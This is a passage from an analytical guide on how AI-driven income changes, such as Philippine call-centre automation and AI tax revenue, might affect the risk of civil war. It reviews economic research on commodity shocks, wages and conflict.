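Losses may also arrive before gains. A joint ILO and World Bank paper on 135 countries, summarized in eTrade for all's *New ILO-World Bank paper highlights uneven global impact*, found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in poor countries. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports from the same paper that people who could use AI to do their jobs better often lack a reliable internet connection. A bank clerk in a capital city could therefore lose work to AI years before a nurse in the provinces could use it.

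### Outsourcing and call centres

A country can also lose income when firms in other countries adopt AI. If an American bank automates its customer service, the lost jobs may be in Manila or Bangalore.

The Philippines is the obvious test, and its outsourcing industry is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, puts the industry at about 1.9 million workers and 40 billion dollars of revenue in 2025. Contact centres and related services added roughly 60,000 workers, reaching 1.68 million. The industry has cut its jobs target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required jobs to grow by 9.6 per cent a year, and they grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025. Punongbayan sees the cut as partly a correction of excessive optimism. US proposals to discourage firms from moving call centres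 abroad could also slow hiring, and an assessor should not attribute that slowdown to AI.

Revenue in Philippine outsourcing may be starting to grow faster than jobs. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes rising revenue alongside slowing job growth. The industry association expects revenue of 43.3 to 50.5 billion dollars by 2028 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*), which works out to growth of 2.7 to 8.1 per cent a year.

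The calculation below uses these figures to estimate an income shock. Jobs lost equal the number of contact-centre jobs multiplied by the share of their work that AI could do, the share of that work whose buyers switch to AI, and the share of the switched work that new business does not replace. The percentages are assumptions chosen to show the method. Each lost job costs the country 21,000 dollars a year, which is the industry's average revenue per worker. The World Bank puts Philippine GDP at 487 billion dollars.

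| | Moderate case | Severe case | Exposure read as job loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact-centre jobs | 1.68 million | 1.68 million | 1.68 million |
| Work that AI could do | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Buyers who switch | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Not replaced by new business | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Jobs lost | 252,000 | 968,000 | 1.68 million |
| Revenue lost, as a share of GDP | 1.1% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
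| Loss if people recover half in other work | 0.5% | 2.1% | not considered |

Treating every exposed job as lost gives a shock more than six times as large as the moderate case, before anyone has found another job. The severe case is still serious. Call-centre workers' wages also support cooks, drivers and landlords. If each dollar the workers lost cost these people another 50 cents, the 2.1 per cent loss would grow to about 3.1 per cent. For comparison, Brückner's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa was for a 5 per cent fall in income per head.

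Revenue is a rough measure of income, since some of it pays for foreign software or goes to foreign owners. Who loses income also depends on who automates the work. If American clients replace the call centre with their own AI, the Philippines loses the revenue and the taxes on it. If the Philippine firm automates and keeps the contract, national income may hardly change, but a quarter of a million people lose their wages.

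An assessor should also run a favourable case. If revenue reaches the top of the association's range, the industry will bring in 10.5 billion dollars more in 2028 than in 2025, an increase equal to 2.2 per cent of present GDP.

These totals don't show where the losses fall. Philippine call centres are mostly in Manila, Cebu and other cities and employ fairly educated people, while the country's insurgencies have mostly been in the countryside and in Muslim parts of Mindanao. The same loss of income would be more worrying in a country where call centres were the main employer of an excluded group.

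### Factories, remittances and exports

Factories employ many more people in poor countries than call centres do, but the threat to factory jobs is more speculative. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that AI could erode the advantage of cheap labour, first in online services and later, through robots, in manufacturing. Suppose the labour in a shirt costs 1 dollar in Bangladesh and 8 in Ohio. If a robot cuts the Ohio cost to 1.50, the saving on shipping could be enough to move the order there. Bangladesh would then lose jobs and export income without adopting AI itself. The argument depends on robots becoming cheap and reliable enough to sew, and AI's ability to answer emails is little evidence that this will happen soon.

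Remittances, the money that migrants send home, could fall if AI takes migrants' jobs. Many migrants from poor countries build houses, clean or look after old people, so most of this income looks safe for now. Migrants who work as programmers or accountants are more exposed. A general slump in the host country would hurt both groups. If call centres in poor countries cut jobs, more people might emigrate, which would eventually raise remittances.

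AI can raise or lower income from other exports. Developing countries produce several of the minerals used in AI hardware, and the World Bank finds that low- and middle-income countries' exports to the AI industry are growing. These exports bring in money, but people may also fight for control of the mines. Data centres may push up energy prices, which would help countries that sell fuel and hurt those that import it. If the investment boom ended suddenly, countries that relied on it would face an ordinary commodity bust.

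### How AI could raise incomes

Higher incomes would presumably lower the risk of conflict, so an assessment that counts only losses will overstate that risk. The World Bank gives some promising examples of gains. In Ghana, pupils who used a maths tutor called Rori by text message for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year of learning in eight months, at a cost of about 5 dollars each. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, recognised diseased leaves better than government farm advisers did.

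Neither result measures income. A farmer who knows what is wrong with a crop still has to afford the treatment. If the advice works, the gain could be substantial. In a country where farming makes up 20 per cent of national income, advice that raised output by 5 per cent on half of it would add 0.5 per cent to national income, as much as the Philippines would lose in the moderate case. The gain would also reach villages, which outsourcing never did. But if everyone's harvest improves, crop prices may fall, and some of the benefit will pass from farmers to people who buy food.

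It is unclear whether the poorest would gain most from AI. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 15 per cent, with the largest gains for the least experienced. But in Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only small businesses that were already doing well, apparently because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

Access is a more basic problem. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked a consistent internet connection in 2024, and a third lacked regular electricity. The World Bank suggests in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that poor countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but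 only if governments close such gaps quickly.

Estimates of income gains from AI should be scaled down, as estimates of losses are, to account for how many people can use a tool, how many will, and how much more they will earn. They should also specify when the gains will arrive. Better farm advice could raise incomes at the next harvest, but a ten-year-old in Ghana who learns maths faster today will not earn a higher wage until well into the 2030s.

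## Judging whether lost income would push people into armed groups

An assessor who thinks AI might cut a country's income by 2 per cent still has to estimate how much that would raise the risk of civil war. The best evidence comes from natural experiments based on droughts and swings in world prices. The first results were dramatic. Later researchers corrected them several times, but people still quote the early numbers, so this section covers the research in chronological order.

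### Rainfall in Africa

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Farmers irrigate only about 1 per cent of cropland in the median African country, so a dry year cuts national income. The researchers first estimated how rainfall affected growth. Rainfall 10 per cent higher than the year before added about 0.5 percentage points to that year's growth and 0.3 points to the next year's. They then isolated the part of growth that rainfall could account for and checked whether conflict was more common after that part fell.

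"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" found that a 5-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of an internal armed conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflicts were under way in 27 per cent of the country-years studied, so this was an increase of nearly half. For conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, the increase was about 7 points from an average of 17 per cent, though that estimate was less certain.

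A typical swing in rainfall, about 20 per cent from one year to the next, changed growth by only about 1 point, so the famous figure for a 5-point drop is extrapolated from much smaller effects. Miguel and colleagues call rainfall a somewhat weak predictor of growth, which makes the second step less reliable. Like Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, they studied mainly incidence rather than onset.

The economist Antonio Ciccone (2011) raised a more serious problem in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Miguel and colleagues had measured rainfall as a change from the previous year, but rain tends to return to normal after an unusual year. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimetres, has one wet year with 1,250, and then gets 1,000 again. Rainfall has fallen by 20 per cent without a drought. If a conflict breaks out next, researchers using this measure would attribute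 it to the fall, when the wet year may have had more to do with it.

The algebra shows how misleading this can be. Let the chance of conflict depend on the logarithm of rainfall this year, last year and the year before, with weights α₀, α₁ and α₂. If rainfall in one year is unrelated to rainfall in the next, a regression that uses only rainfall growth gives last year's growth the coefficient

b = (α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂) / 3

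In an example with weights of 1, 1 and 2, more rain always makes conflict more likely, because all three weights are positive. Yet b is −2/3, which wrongly suggests that a drop in rainfall causes conflict.

Ciccone found something close to this in the original data. Conflict was not significantly more common one year after low rainfall. It was more common two years after high rainfall, which nobody had predicted and which is hard to explain by poverty. With data up to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rain and conflict.

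Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their result holds if they use the level of rainfall to predict growth, but accepted that rainfall had become a poorer predictor of African growth since 2000. Miguel (2011), in *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, suggests this may be because African economies had grown so much outside farming, or because policy had changed as democracy spread.

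Even if the original result is right, it does not show whether low wages or weak states explain the link between poverty and war. A failed harvest cuts both wages and tax revenue, and Miguel concedes that the rainfall studies cannot separate their effects.

### World prices and new wars

World commodity prices are in one respect a better test than rain, because a small exporter cannot affect them and price changes tend to last. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) assembled data on 65 commodities and 118 low- and middle-income countries. They found that price shocks had no effect on new conflict, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. The opportunity-cost effect should appear when the price of a poor, unstable country's main export collapses.

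Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, though this evidence was weak. Bazzi and Blattman took this as a sign that governments with more revenue fight rebels better and that people with higher incomes have less reason to keep fighting. In an earlier version of the paper, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) went further and argued that errors and publication bias, journals' preference for striking results, had probably distorted the whole literature.

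But a national average can hide opposite effects in different parts of a country. Researchers studying smaller areas were finding stronger links. Miguel's survey cites studies linking economic setbacks to rebel recruitment in Burundi and to Hindu-Muslim riots in India. The most influential of these local studies is about Colombia.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In a 2013 study of the Colombian war, the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas used records of more than 21,000 violent events between 1988 and 2005. The records came from newspapers and from a network of Catholic priests, who reported on remote places that journalists rarely reached. Left-wing guerrillas, including the FARC, the largest group, had been fighting the government since the 1960s, and right-wing paramilitaries joined as a third force during the 1990s.

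Coffee and oil were two of Colombia's largest exports, and they employ very different numbers of people. Pickers harvest Colombian coffee by hand, often on steep slopes, and in 1997 the crop provided 30 per cent of rural employment. Oil needs expensive equipment and few workers. Dube and Vargas compared how violence changed across 978 municipalities as the two prices moved. In simplified form, their equation is:

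violence = municipality effect + year effect + λ × (oil output × log oil price) + ρ × (coffee area × log coffee price) + other controls

The municipality and year effects serve the same purpose as Brückner's fixed effects, but for municipalities instead of countries. A negative ρ means that violence rises more in coffee-growing municipalities than elsewhere when the coffee price falls, and a positive λ means that it rises more in oil-producing municipalities than elsewhere when the oil price rises.

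Violence could have affected coffee prices as well as the reverse, because Colombia exported so much coffee that fighting in its coffee regions could push up the world price. Dube and Vargas therefore used price movements that came from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia, which were unrelated to where violence occurred within Colombia. Frost ruined Brazilian harvests in 1994 and the price rose. Brazil then planted in frost-free regions, Vietnam also expanded production, and the price collapsed.

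Between 1997 and 2003 the coffee price fell by 68 per cent. As a result, the average coffee municipality had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more deaths than municipalities that grew no coffee. These increases were from a low base, since the average municipality had a guerrilla attack about once every two years and a paramilitary attack about once every thirteen.

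Wages and working hours also fell most where people grew the most coffee, as the opportunity-cost effect requires. Armed groups were recruiting, and paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum. The FARC usually paid nothing but gave its members food and clothing, which former fighters described as an attraction in hard times.

With oil, violence increased when the price rose. A 137 per cent price increase between 1998 and 2005 led to 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil municipalities. Local wages did not rise enough to offset this effect, but municipal revenue rose because Colombian law gave local governments a share of the value of the oil they produced. Armed groups could take that money by threatening mayors or forcing them to award contracts to favoured firms, and kidnappings of politicians and community leaders increased. This is an example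 of the prize effect, but it is unclear whether oil is a good model for AI wealth.

Dube and Vargas found the coffee pattern again in sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and the oil pattern in coal and gold. They also tested a rival explanation, that ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca and the drug trade had brought the violence. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee municipalities.

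Dube and Vargas's study is convincing, but Colombia had already been at war for decades. The two main guerrilla groups had at least 20,000 fighters between them, and the paramilitaries had more than 15,000 at their peak. Anyone who lost work on a coffee farm could find an armed group to join. Dube and Vargas show that lost income can intensify such a war, but they cannot tell from their data whether it can start one.

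### The average of 46 natural experiments

By 2020 there were over 350 quantitative studies of commodity prices and conflict, and prominent ones had contradictory findings. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of the 46 that qualified as natural experiments. Of these, 37 had estimates that could be put on a common scale, 88 in all.

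They found no overall effect of commodity prices on conflict. Different commodities had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out, as the Colombian results would suggest. Higher crop prices reduced conflict, while higher oil and gas prices increased it. Higher prices also increased conflict for minerals that people can dig up with simple tools, such as some diamonds and gold. Mining these minerals employs many workers, but the minerals are also easy to steal.

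| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect of higher prices in these studies | Average if true effects differ between places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Small-scale mining | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (weakly significant) |
| Commercial mining | 4 | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |
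| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 (not significant) | +0.006 (not significant) |

The figures show how many standard deviations conflict changes for each standard deviation change in price. Attacks are so rare and erratic that even figures this small can mean a large change relative to the average. In an earlier draft, Blair and colleagues calculate that the farm figure implies that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

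The last column of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. The −0.021 for farm products is the average effect in places that researchers have already studied. An estimate for a new setting has to allow for the true effect to differ from place to place, and the average then shrinks to −0.009 and is no longer statistically significant. Blair and colleagues' estimates also imply that effects vary widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. If the effects follow a bell curve, higher farm prices would increase conflict in roughly two places out of five. An assessor should take this uncertainty seriously because AI is a new setting.

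Some of the spread seems to reflect how much of the money from higher prices reaches workers. Crost and Felter, whose study is one of the 46, found that higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where smaller, labour-intensive farms did.

Prices also affect people who buy the product, so the same price change can keep one group out of armed violence and draw another into it. *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2017) found that in food-producing areas, higher food prices reduced fighting over the control of territory but increased violence to seize crops. Farmers had more to lose by leaving their fields, while people who had to buy food were worse off and had more reason to steal it.

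### A different price index and a different answer

The meta-analysis pools the onset of conflicts with their duration and intensity. For the onset of civil war alone, Bazzi and Blattman's finding of no effect still stood. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed their data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007 and got a different result by changing one step in the calculation.

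Most countries export several commodities, so researchers combine the prices into one index for each country, weighting each price by that commodity's share of exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights every year, using average shares from two to four years earlier, while Ciccone kept the weights fixed.

For example, suppose a country exports equal values of coffee and cotton. The coffee price has doubled since the base year, from 100 to 200, and the cotton price is still 100. The index averages the logarithms of the prices, which gives about 141. Growing political trouble then leads farmers in the coffee region to abandon their trees, and coffee drops to a fifth of exports. With updated weights, the index falls to about 115, which looks like a 19 per cent drop in world prices even though neither price has changed. With fixed weights, the index stays at 141.

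Using older export shares doesn't remove the problem, because political trouble can disrupt an economy years before a war begins. Updated weights do have an advantage if they track changes in a country's exports that are unrelated to conflict. But fixed weights are better for isolating the effect of prices, and other researchers have used them widely since the 1990s.

Ciccone found that, with fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices over three years lowered the yearly risk of civil war onset by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30 per cent of the average risk. The reduction was around 40 per cent after 1980, and around 60 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa in those years. With updated weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and not statistically significant.

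This is the most relevant estimate for the onset of civil war, but it isn't settled. When Ciccone used only the price of each country's main farm export, the effect over the full period was not significant. Civil wars are rare, and a sample of this size contains at most about a hundred onsets, so the result could change noticeably if a few wars had started in different years.

It is also somewhat unclear what "onset" means here, because Ciccone counts a civil war as starting when battle deaths reach 1,000 in a calendar year after a year below that level. A small insurgency that suddenly gets much worse therefore counts as a new civil war. Bazzi and Blattman had found no effect on conflict onset at the lower threshold of 25 deaths either. Together, these findings make it seem quite possible that falling incomes mostly turn small conflicts into large ones and seldom start new ones. That would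 also fit what happened in Colombia.

### Factory workers and the unemployed

None of this research is about people who lose a job to a competitor or a machine. The closest case comes from Mexico, where Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2019), in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, studied factory workers who lost their jobs because of competition from China. Towns that happened to make the goods China was exporting in growing quantities lost more jobs than towns that made other things.

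Cocaine trafficking and violence increased where factory jobs disappeared. The effect was strongest in municipalities where international drug-trafficking organisations already operated, and where mainly low-skilled men lost their jobs. Dell and colleagues argue that an existing criminal organisation makes it easier for laid-off workers to find illegal work. Cheap labour also makes a town more profitable for traffickers, who then fight each other to control it.

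The Mexican study is much more relevant to AI than the coffee studies because it covers urban wage-earners whose old jobs were unlikely to come back. But it measures cartel violence, and UCDP does not count fights between cartels as internal armed conflict.

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) found that districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks on the government and its allies, and did not have more attacks that killed civilians. This is evidence against the idea that idle young men join insurgencies, which would predict more attacks where unemployment is higher.

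Berman and colleagues offer two main explanations for why higher unemployment went with fewer attacks, and neither implies that losing a job makes a person more peaceful. Checkpoints and raids may both suppress attacks and keep people from getting to work. Or poor people may be more willing to sell information about insurgents, so the army can buy more tips with the same money when jobs are scarce.

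This study is weaker causal evidence than the Colombian and Mexican ones, because no outside event, such as a frost in Brazil or a surge of Chinese exports, determined who was out of work. But it is a good reason not to infer the risk of rebellion directly from the unemployment rate, and it gives some reason to doubt that job schemes end insurgencies. When people lose their incomes, several things change besides the number of recruits.

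### From harvests and factories to AI

The people in these studies were mostly farm labourers and factory workers. The people who have lost most from AI so far are young, educated city dwellers who hoped for an office career. They may be angry, but the opportunity-cost effect depends on how their remaining options compare with what an armed group offers. The militia in the earlier example pays 6 dollars a day, so a call-centre worker who earned 20 and now earns 10 in a shop is much poorer but still has no financial reason to join. A motorcycle-taxi driver whose passengers were call-centre workers, and whose earnings drop from 7 dollars to 5, does have a financial reason. An assessor should therefore check whether the losses spread to people with low incomes, even if their own work has nothing to do with AI.

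The banana result adds to the worry. Automation generally shifts income from workers to owners, which makes an industry more like a large plantation and less like a small farm. A country's total income could then rise without reducing conflict the way higher crop prices did in Colombia.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel argue on theoretical grounds that temporary losses of income are more dangerous than permanent ones. Suppose two groups dispute land that normally yields 100 a year, but this year's drought cuts the yield to 40. Fighting now means giving up a harvest of only 40, and the winner gets land that will yield 100 in every later year. If the soil were ruined for good, fighting would still mean giving up a harvest of 40, but the land would be worth much less to the winner.

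A lasting loss of income from AI might not give the protection it does in this example. Workers could lose income permanently while the economy as a whole grew, so they would give up less by fighting and the country would be more valuable to control. People can also get through one bad year on savings or help from relatives, which is harder when the work never returns. The evidence from commodity prices and Mexican factories is therefore a better guide to AI than the evidence from rainfall. But a slow loss leaves people more time to move, retrain or claim support. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as it seems to have done in the United States, there may be no moment when thousands of people are suddenly out of work.

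Whether an armed group already exists probably matters most. Colombia had guerrillas and paramilitaries, and the Mexican towns with the worst violence had traffickers. There is much less evidence that lost income creates an armed group where none exists. Starting one requires raising money, finding weapons and surviving the first months of police attention, and having many unemployed graduates does not make any of that easy.

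Ciccone's estimate gives a rough guide to the size of the effect, assuming that price falls and rises have equal and opposite effects. A one-standard-deviation fall in farm prices is about 17 per cent over three years. If the affected exports earn a tenth of national income, the direct loss is 1.7 per cent of GDP, close to the 2.1 per cent in the severe case for Philippine call centres. If the effect grows in proportion to the loss, the call-centre case would raise a starting risk of 1.2 per cent a year to about 1.6 per cent.

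That increase is plausible for a country where an armed group already recruits from the people who would lose income. It is almost certainly too high if the losses fall in cities far from any fighting. For a country with no armed group, a reasonable estimate starts at zero and rises only if there is evidence that somebody is organising one.

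## Judging whether AI wealth would strengthen the state or make it a prize

AI could change how much people stand to gain from fighting, as well as their wages, because it may bring large profits to owners of capital and large tax receipts to some governments. That money could pay for police and clinics, or people could fight over it.

### Workers and looters

*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models how changes in an economy affect both wages and the prize. The model has two industries, one that relies mainly on capital, as oil does, and one that relies mainly on labour, as coffee does. People can also stop working and live by taking what others produce, from stealing car stereos to running a guerrilla army that taxes a territory.

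People move between working and looting until both pay the same. Let L be the number of people, L_A the number who loot, K the amount of capital, w the wage and r the return on a unit of capital. If looters take a fraction A of all income, the two options pay the same when

A = L_A / ((r/w) × K + L)

More looters take more in total, but each extra looter adds less than the last because they compete for the same goods. The key term is r/w, the return on capital relative to the wage. When it rises, looting pays better than work, and people move from work to looting until the two pay the same again.

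Better technology in the capital-intensive industry raises the return on capital relative to wages (r/w). That industry grows and draws capital and workers from the labour-intensive one, which releases more workers than the growing industry will hire at the old wage. Wages fall and the return on capital rises, so people give up less income by looting and have more to take. This happens even if the technology replaces no workers.

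The table shows a case with 100 people and 100 units of capital, using formulas from one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples. The starting wage of 10 is arbitrary.

| | Before | After the capital-intensive industry becomes 4% more productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage before looting | 10.00 | 9.62 |
| Return on a unit of capital before looting | 8.00 | 8.65 |
| Looters | 30 | 40 |
| Share of income looted | 17% | 21% |
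| Total income | 1,500 | 1,442 |
| What each worker keeps and each looter takes | 8.33 | 7.59 |

The country gets poorer despite its better technology because ten more people have stopped producing. Owners of capital still gain a little, keeping 683 instead of 667. In another of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, a large enough improvement leaves even the owners worse off. These numbers mean little for real countries, where far fewer than 30 per cent of people live by looting, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

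If capital cannot move between industries, a boom in the capital-intensive industry can increase looting even while it raises wages, as long as capital income grows faster than wages. An assessor who learns that AI has raised wages by 2 per cent therefore also needs to know whether profits grew faster.

### Where AI profits arise

In a country that sells AI services, AI looks much like the technology in this model, because a data centre costs a great deal to build and employs few people once running. But most countries will host few data centres and make no advanced chips. If an American client replaces a Manila call centre with AI, wages fall in Manila, but Philippine rebels cannot seize the added profits because they are earned in California.

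If a country has no capital, K is zero and the wage drops out of the equation, leaving A = L_A / L. Lower wages then reduce what looters give up by the same proportion as what they can take from other workers, so the number of looters stays the same. Real countries have land, mines and ports, which become more tempting to loot when wages fall, but the effect is weaker than it would be if AI profits were earned within the country.

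The model also assumes a single wage for everyone, but in practice the wage that matters is that of people who might fight. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that changes favouring skilled over unskilled workers also increase looting. AI that mostly undercuts office workers could reduce looting by narrowing the pay gap between clerks and labourers. Because the model does not separate crime from rebellion, the extra looting it predicts could consist entirely of ordinary crime such as burglary.

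### AI revenue compared with oil

In Fearon and Laitin's model, oil exporters were about twice as likely each year as other countries to have a civil war break out. Applying that figure to AI exporters requires first understanding what makes oil worth fighting for.

Rebels who capture an oil field or a diamond mine can sell its output year after year. To earn a steady income from a captured data centre, they would need cheap electricity, cooling, a fast network connection and customers willing to do business with them. They could sell the chips, but only once. The owners could meanwhile run their software somewhere else.

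Tax revenue is easier to seize. Armed groups in Colombia profited from oil largely by extorting the local governments that received a share of its value, and towns that depend on data-centre taxes could face the same extortion. National tax revenue goes to whoever controls the government, including soldiers who take over in a coup. AI wealth therefore seems more likely to encourage fights for control of the government than separatist wars. A region that secedes would keep its oil fields, but a company can build its next data centre elsewhere. That mobility also makes the government less worth seizing, since a violent takeover could drive away the companies that pay the taxes.

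For many poor countries, the closest equivalent to oil will be the minerals used in AI hardware. Keeping rebels out of the mineral trade would not remove the danger of conflict. Dal Bó and Dal Bó argue that even diamonds that rebels never handle can increase conflict, because a more valuable mine raises the return on capital relative to wages across the whole economy.

Their model also gives a reason to distrust simple comparisons between oil exporters and other countries. In it, fighting draws people out of labour-intensive work, which leaves capital-intensive industries such as oil with a larger share of the economy. Some countries may therefore depend on oil partly because they have had so much conflict.

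### What control of the government is worth

How much a group gains by capturing the state depends on the rules for sharing revenue. *The Logic of Political Violence* (Besley and Persson, 2010) models a country with two groups of equal size. The group in power pays for public services that everyone uses and hands out what is left, but political institutions force it to give some of that money to the other group.

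Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and its government collects 100 dollars a head and spends 60 on services, leaving 40. Under weak institutions, the ruling group has to give the other group only a tenth of the remainder. Its own members get 72 dollars each and the others get 8, so control of the government is worth 64 dollars a person. Under strong institutions that require a 55 to 45 split, the amounts are 44 and 36, and control is worth only 8. If AI brought in an extra 40 dollars a head and spending on services stayed the same, the value of control would double to 128 dollars under the weak institutions and 16 under the strong ones.

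In the model, violence depends on the ratio of spare revenue to the wage. When the ratio is low, there is peace. As it rises, the government begins to repress an opposition that has not taken up arms, and at still higher values both sides fight. If institutions guarantee an equal split of the revenue, nobody fights, however large the revenue is.

Countries with strong institutions have historically had less civil war and less repression. Between 1950 and 2005, the 26 countries that Besley and Persson place in this group spent 2.8 per cent of years in civil war and 3.7 per cent in repression without civil war, compared with 15 and 8 per cent for other countries. Besley and Persson count conflicts that killed more than 1,000 people in total, a looser definition than 1,000 in a year. Most of the 26 countries are also rich, so institutions may explain only part of the gap.

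A better test compares each country with itself over time. Besley and Persson studied the effects of natural disasters, which cut wages and bring in aid, and of temporary seats on the UN Security Council during the Cold War, which brought aid because the great powers wanted the members' support. Both raised the chance of repression or civil war, but only in countries with weak institutions. Most of the effect seemed to come from aid.

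Aid is a reasonable stand-in for AI revenue, because a government can receive either without taxing many workers. However, a Security Council seat may also have brought military aid, which would affect fighting in other ways. The evidence from export revenue is weaker. *The Incidence of Civil War*, an earlier paper by Besley and Persson, found that higher world prices for a country's exports predicted more civil war. The 2010 version no longer relies on prices, and Bazzi and Blattman found no such effect on new conflicts.

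AI revenue should therefore add little or nothing to an assessor's estimate of civil war risk in a country like Norway. It should add more where one group controls the budget and the courts cannot stop that group from keeping the money.

### The intelligence curse

Some writers expect AI revenue to change the institutions themselves. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments look after ordinary people because those people pay taxes, directly or through the firms that employ them, and can remove rulers by voting or revolting. If AI could do nearly all paid work, governments would get their money from AI companies and the firms using their systems. Schools would no longer pay for themselves by producing better-paid taxpayers, so governments would have less reason to hire human teachers, even if parents still wanted them.

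Drago and Laine base this on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

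The share of a state's revenue that comes from a resource is, by itself, a poor guide to whether that wealth will strengthen the state. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than 300,000 dollars per citizen and most Congolese live in extreme poverty. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

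Autocracies also differ in how much their citizens benefit from resource wealth. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above 8,000 dollars a head between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

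Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take such concessions back, and that advanced AI would help rulers detect and defeat nearly any uprising. If they are right, the intelligence curse would mainly lead to poverty and repression rather than civil war. A government that neglects its people does not necessarily face a rebellion. Equatorial Guinea, for example, kept the same ruler through decades of neglect.

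Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about "gradual disempowerment", a term they introduced in 2025 to contrast a slow loss of human influence with a sudden takeover by AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this incentive weakens as AI replaces workers. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still.

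*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, objects that people would still own the capital. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could take more than half of that income in tax and give it to people. A slow process would also leave time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

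Ownership does little for people who own nothing, and even according to the notes, power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. That possibility matters more for the risk of civil war than whether all humans would lose control. A state run for a few people is a valuable prize for everyone else if they have any chance of taking it. In Carvalho's extreme scenario, even the prize is uncertain, because concentration damages society so badly that human productivity collapses and AI may never bring the expected growth.

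All these arguments concern AI that replaces most workers, which has not happened anywhere. That makes them a weak basis for raising this year's estimate of civil war risk, though they are a reason to reassess the risk as government revenue changes.

### When the tax base shrinks

Countries that import AI may instead lose tax revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that payroll taxes could bring in less money just as more people need unemployment benefits and retraining. An employer who replaces a clerk with software stops paying payroll tax on the clerk's wages, and an AI system is not a taxable person. If the software comes from abroad, most of the profit probably goes abroad too.

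Job losses from AI could hurt poor countries more than their small number of exposed jobs suggests, because salaried office workers are among the few people whose wages the government can easily tax. Suppose taxes on wages bring in 20 per cent of revenue and workers in exposed jobs pay half of that. If a third of those jobs disappear and nothing replaces them, the government loses 3.3 per cent of its revenue (20 × 1/2 × 1/3). It could recover some of this by taxing AI subscriptions or the higher profits of local firms that adopt AI.

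Theories disagree about how a loss of government revenue affects the risk of civil war. In Besley and Persson's model, less revenue makes control of the state a smaller prize and so reduces violence, unless wages fall even faster. But the model assumes that how easily an opposition can organise and fight does not change. Fearon and Laitin's view of state strength implies that rebels survive more easily when the government cannot pay its police or repair its roads.

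Ciccone's link between farm prices and civil war onset fits the more worrying view. Like the rainfall studies, it cannot separate the effect of a weaker government from the effect of lower wages, so it is safest to ask what a particular government would cut first. A 3 per cent loss of revenue matters much more if it leaves soldiers in a restless province unpaid than if it delays a new stadium.

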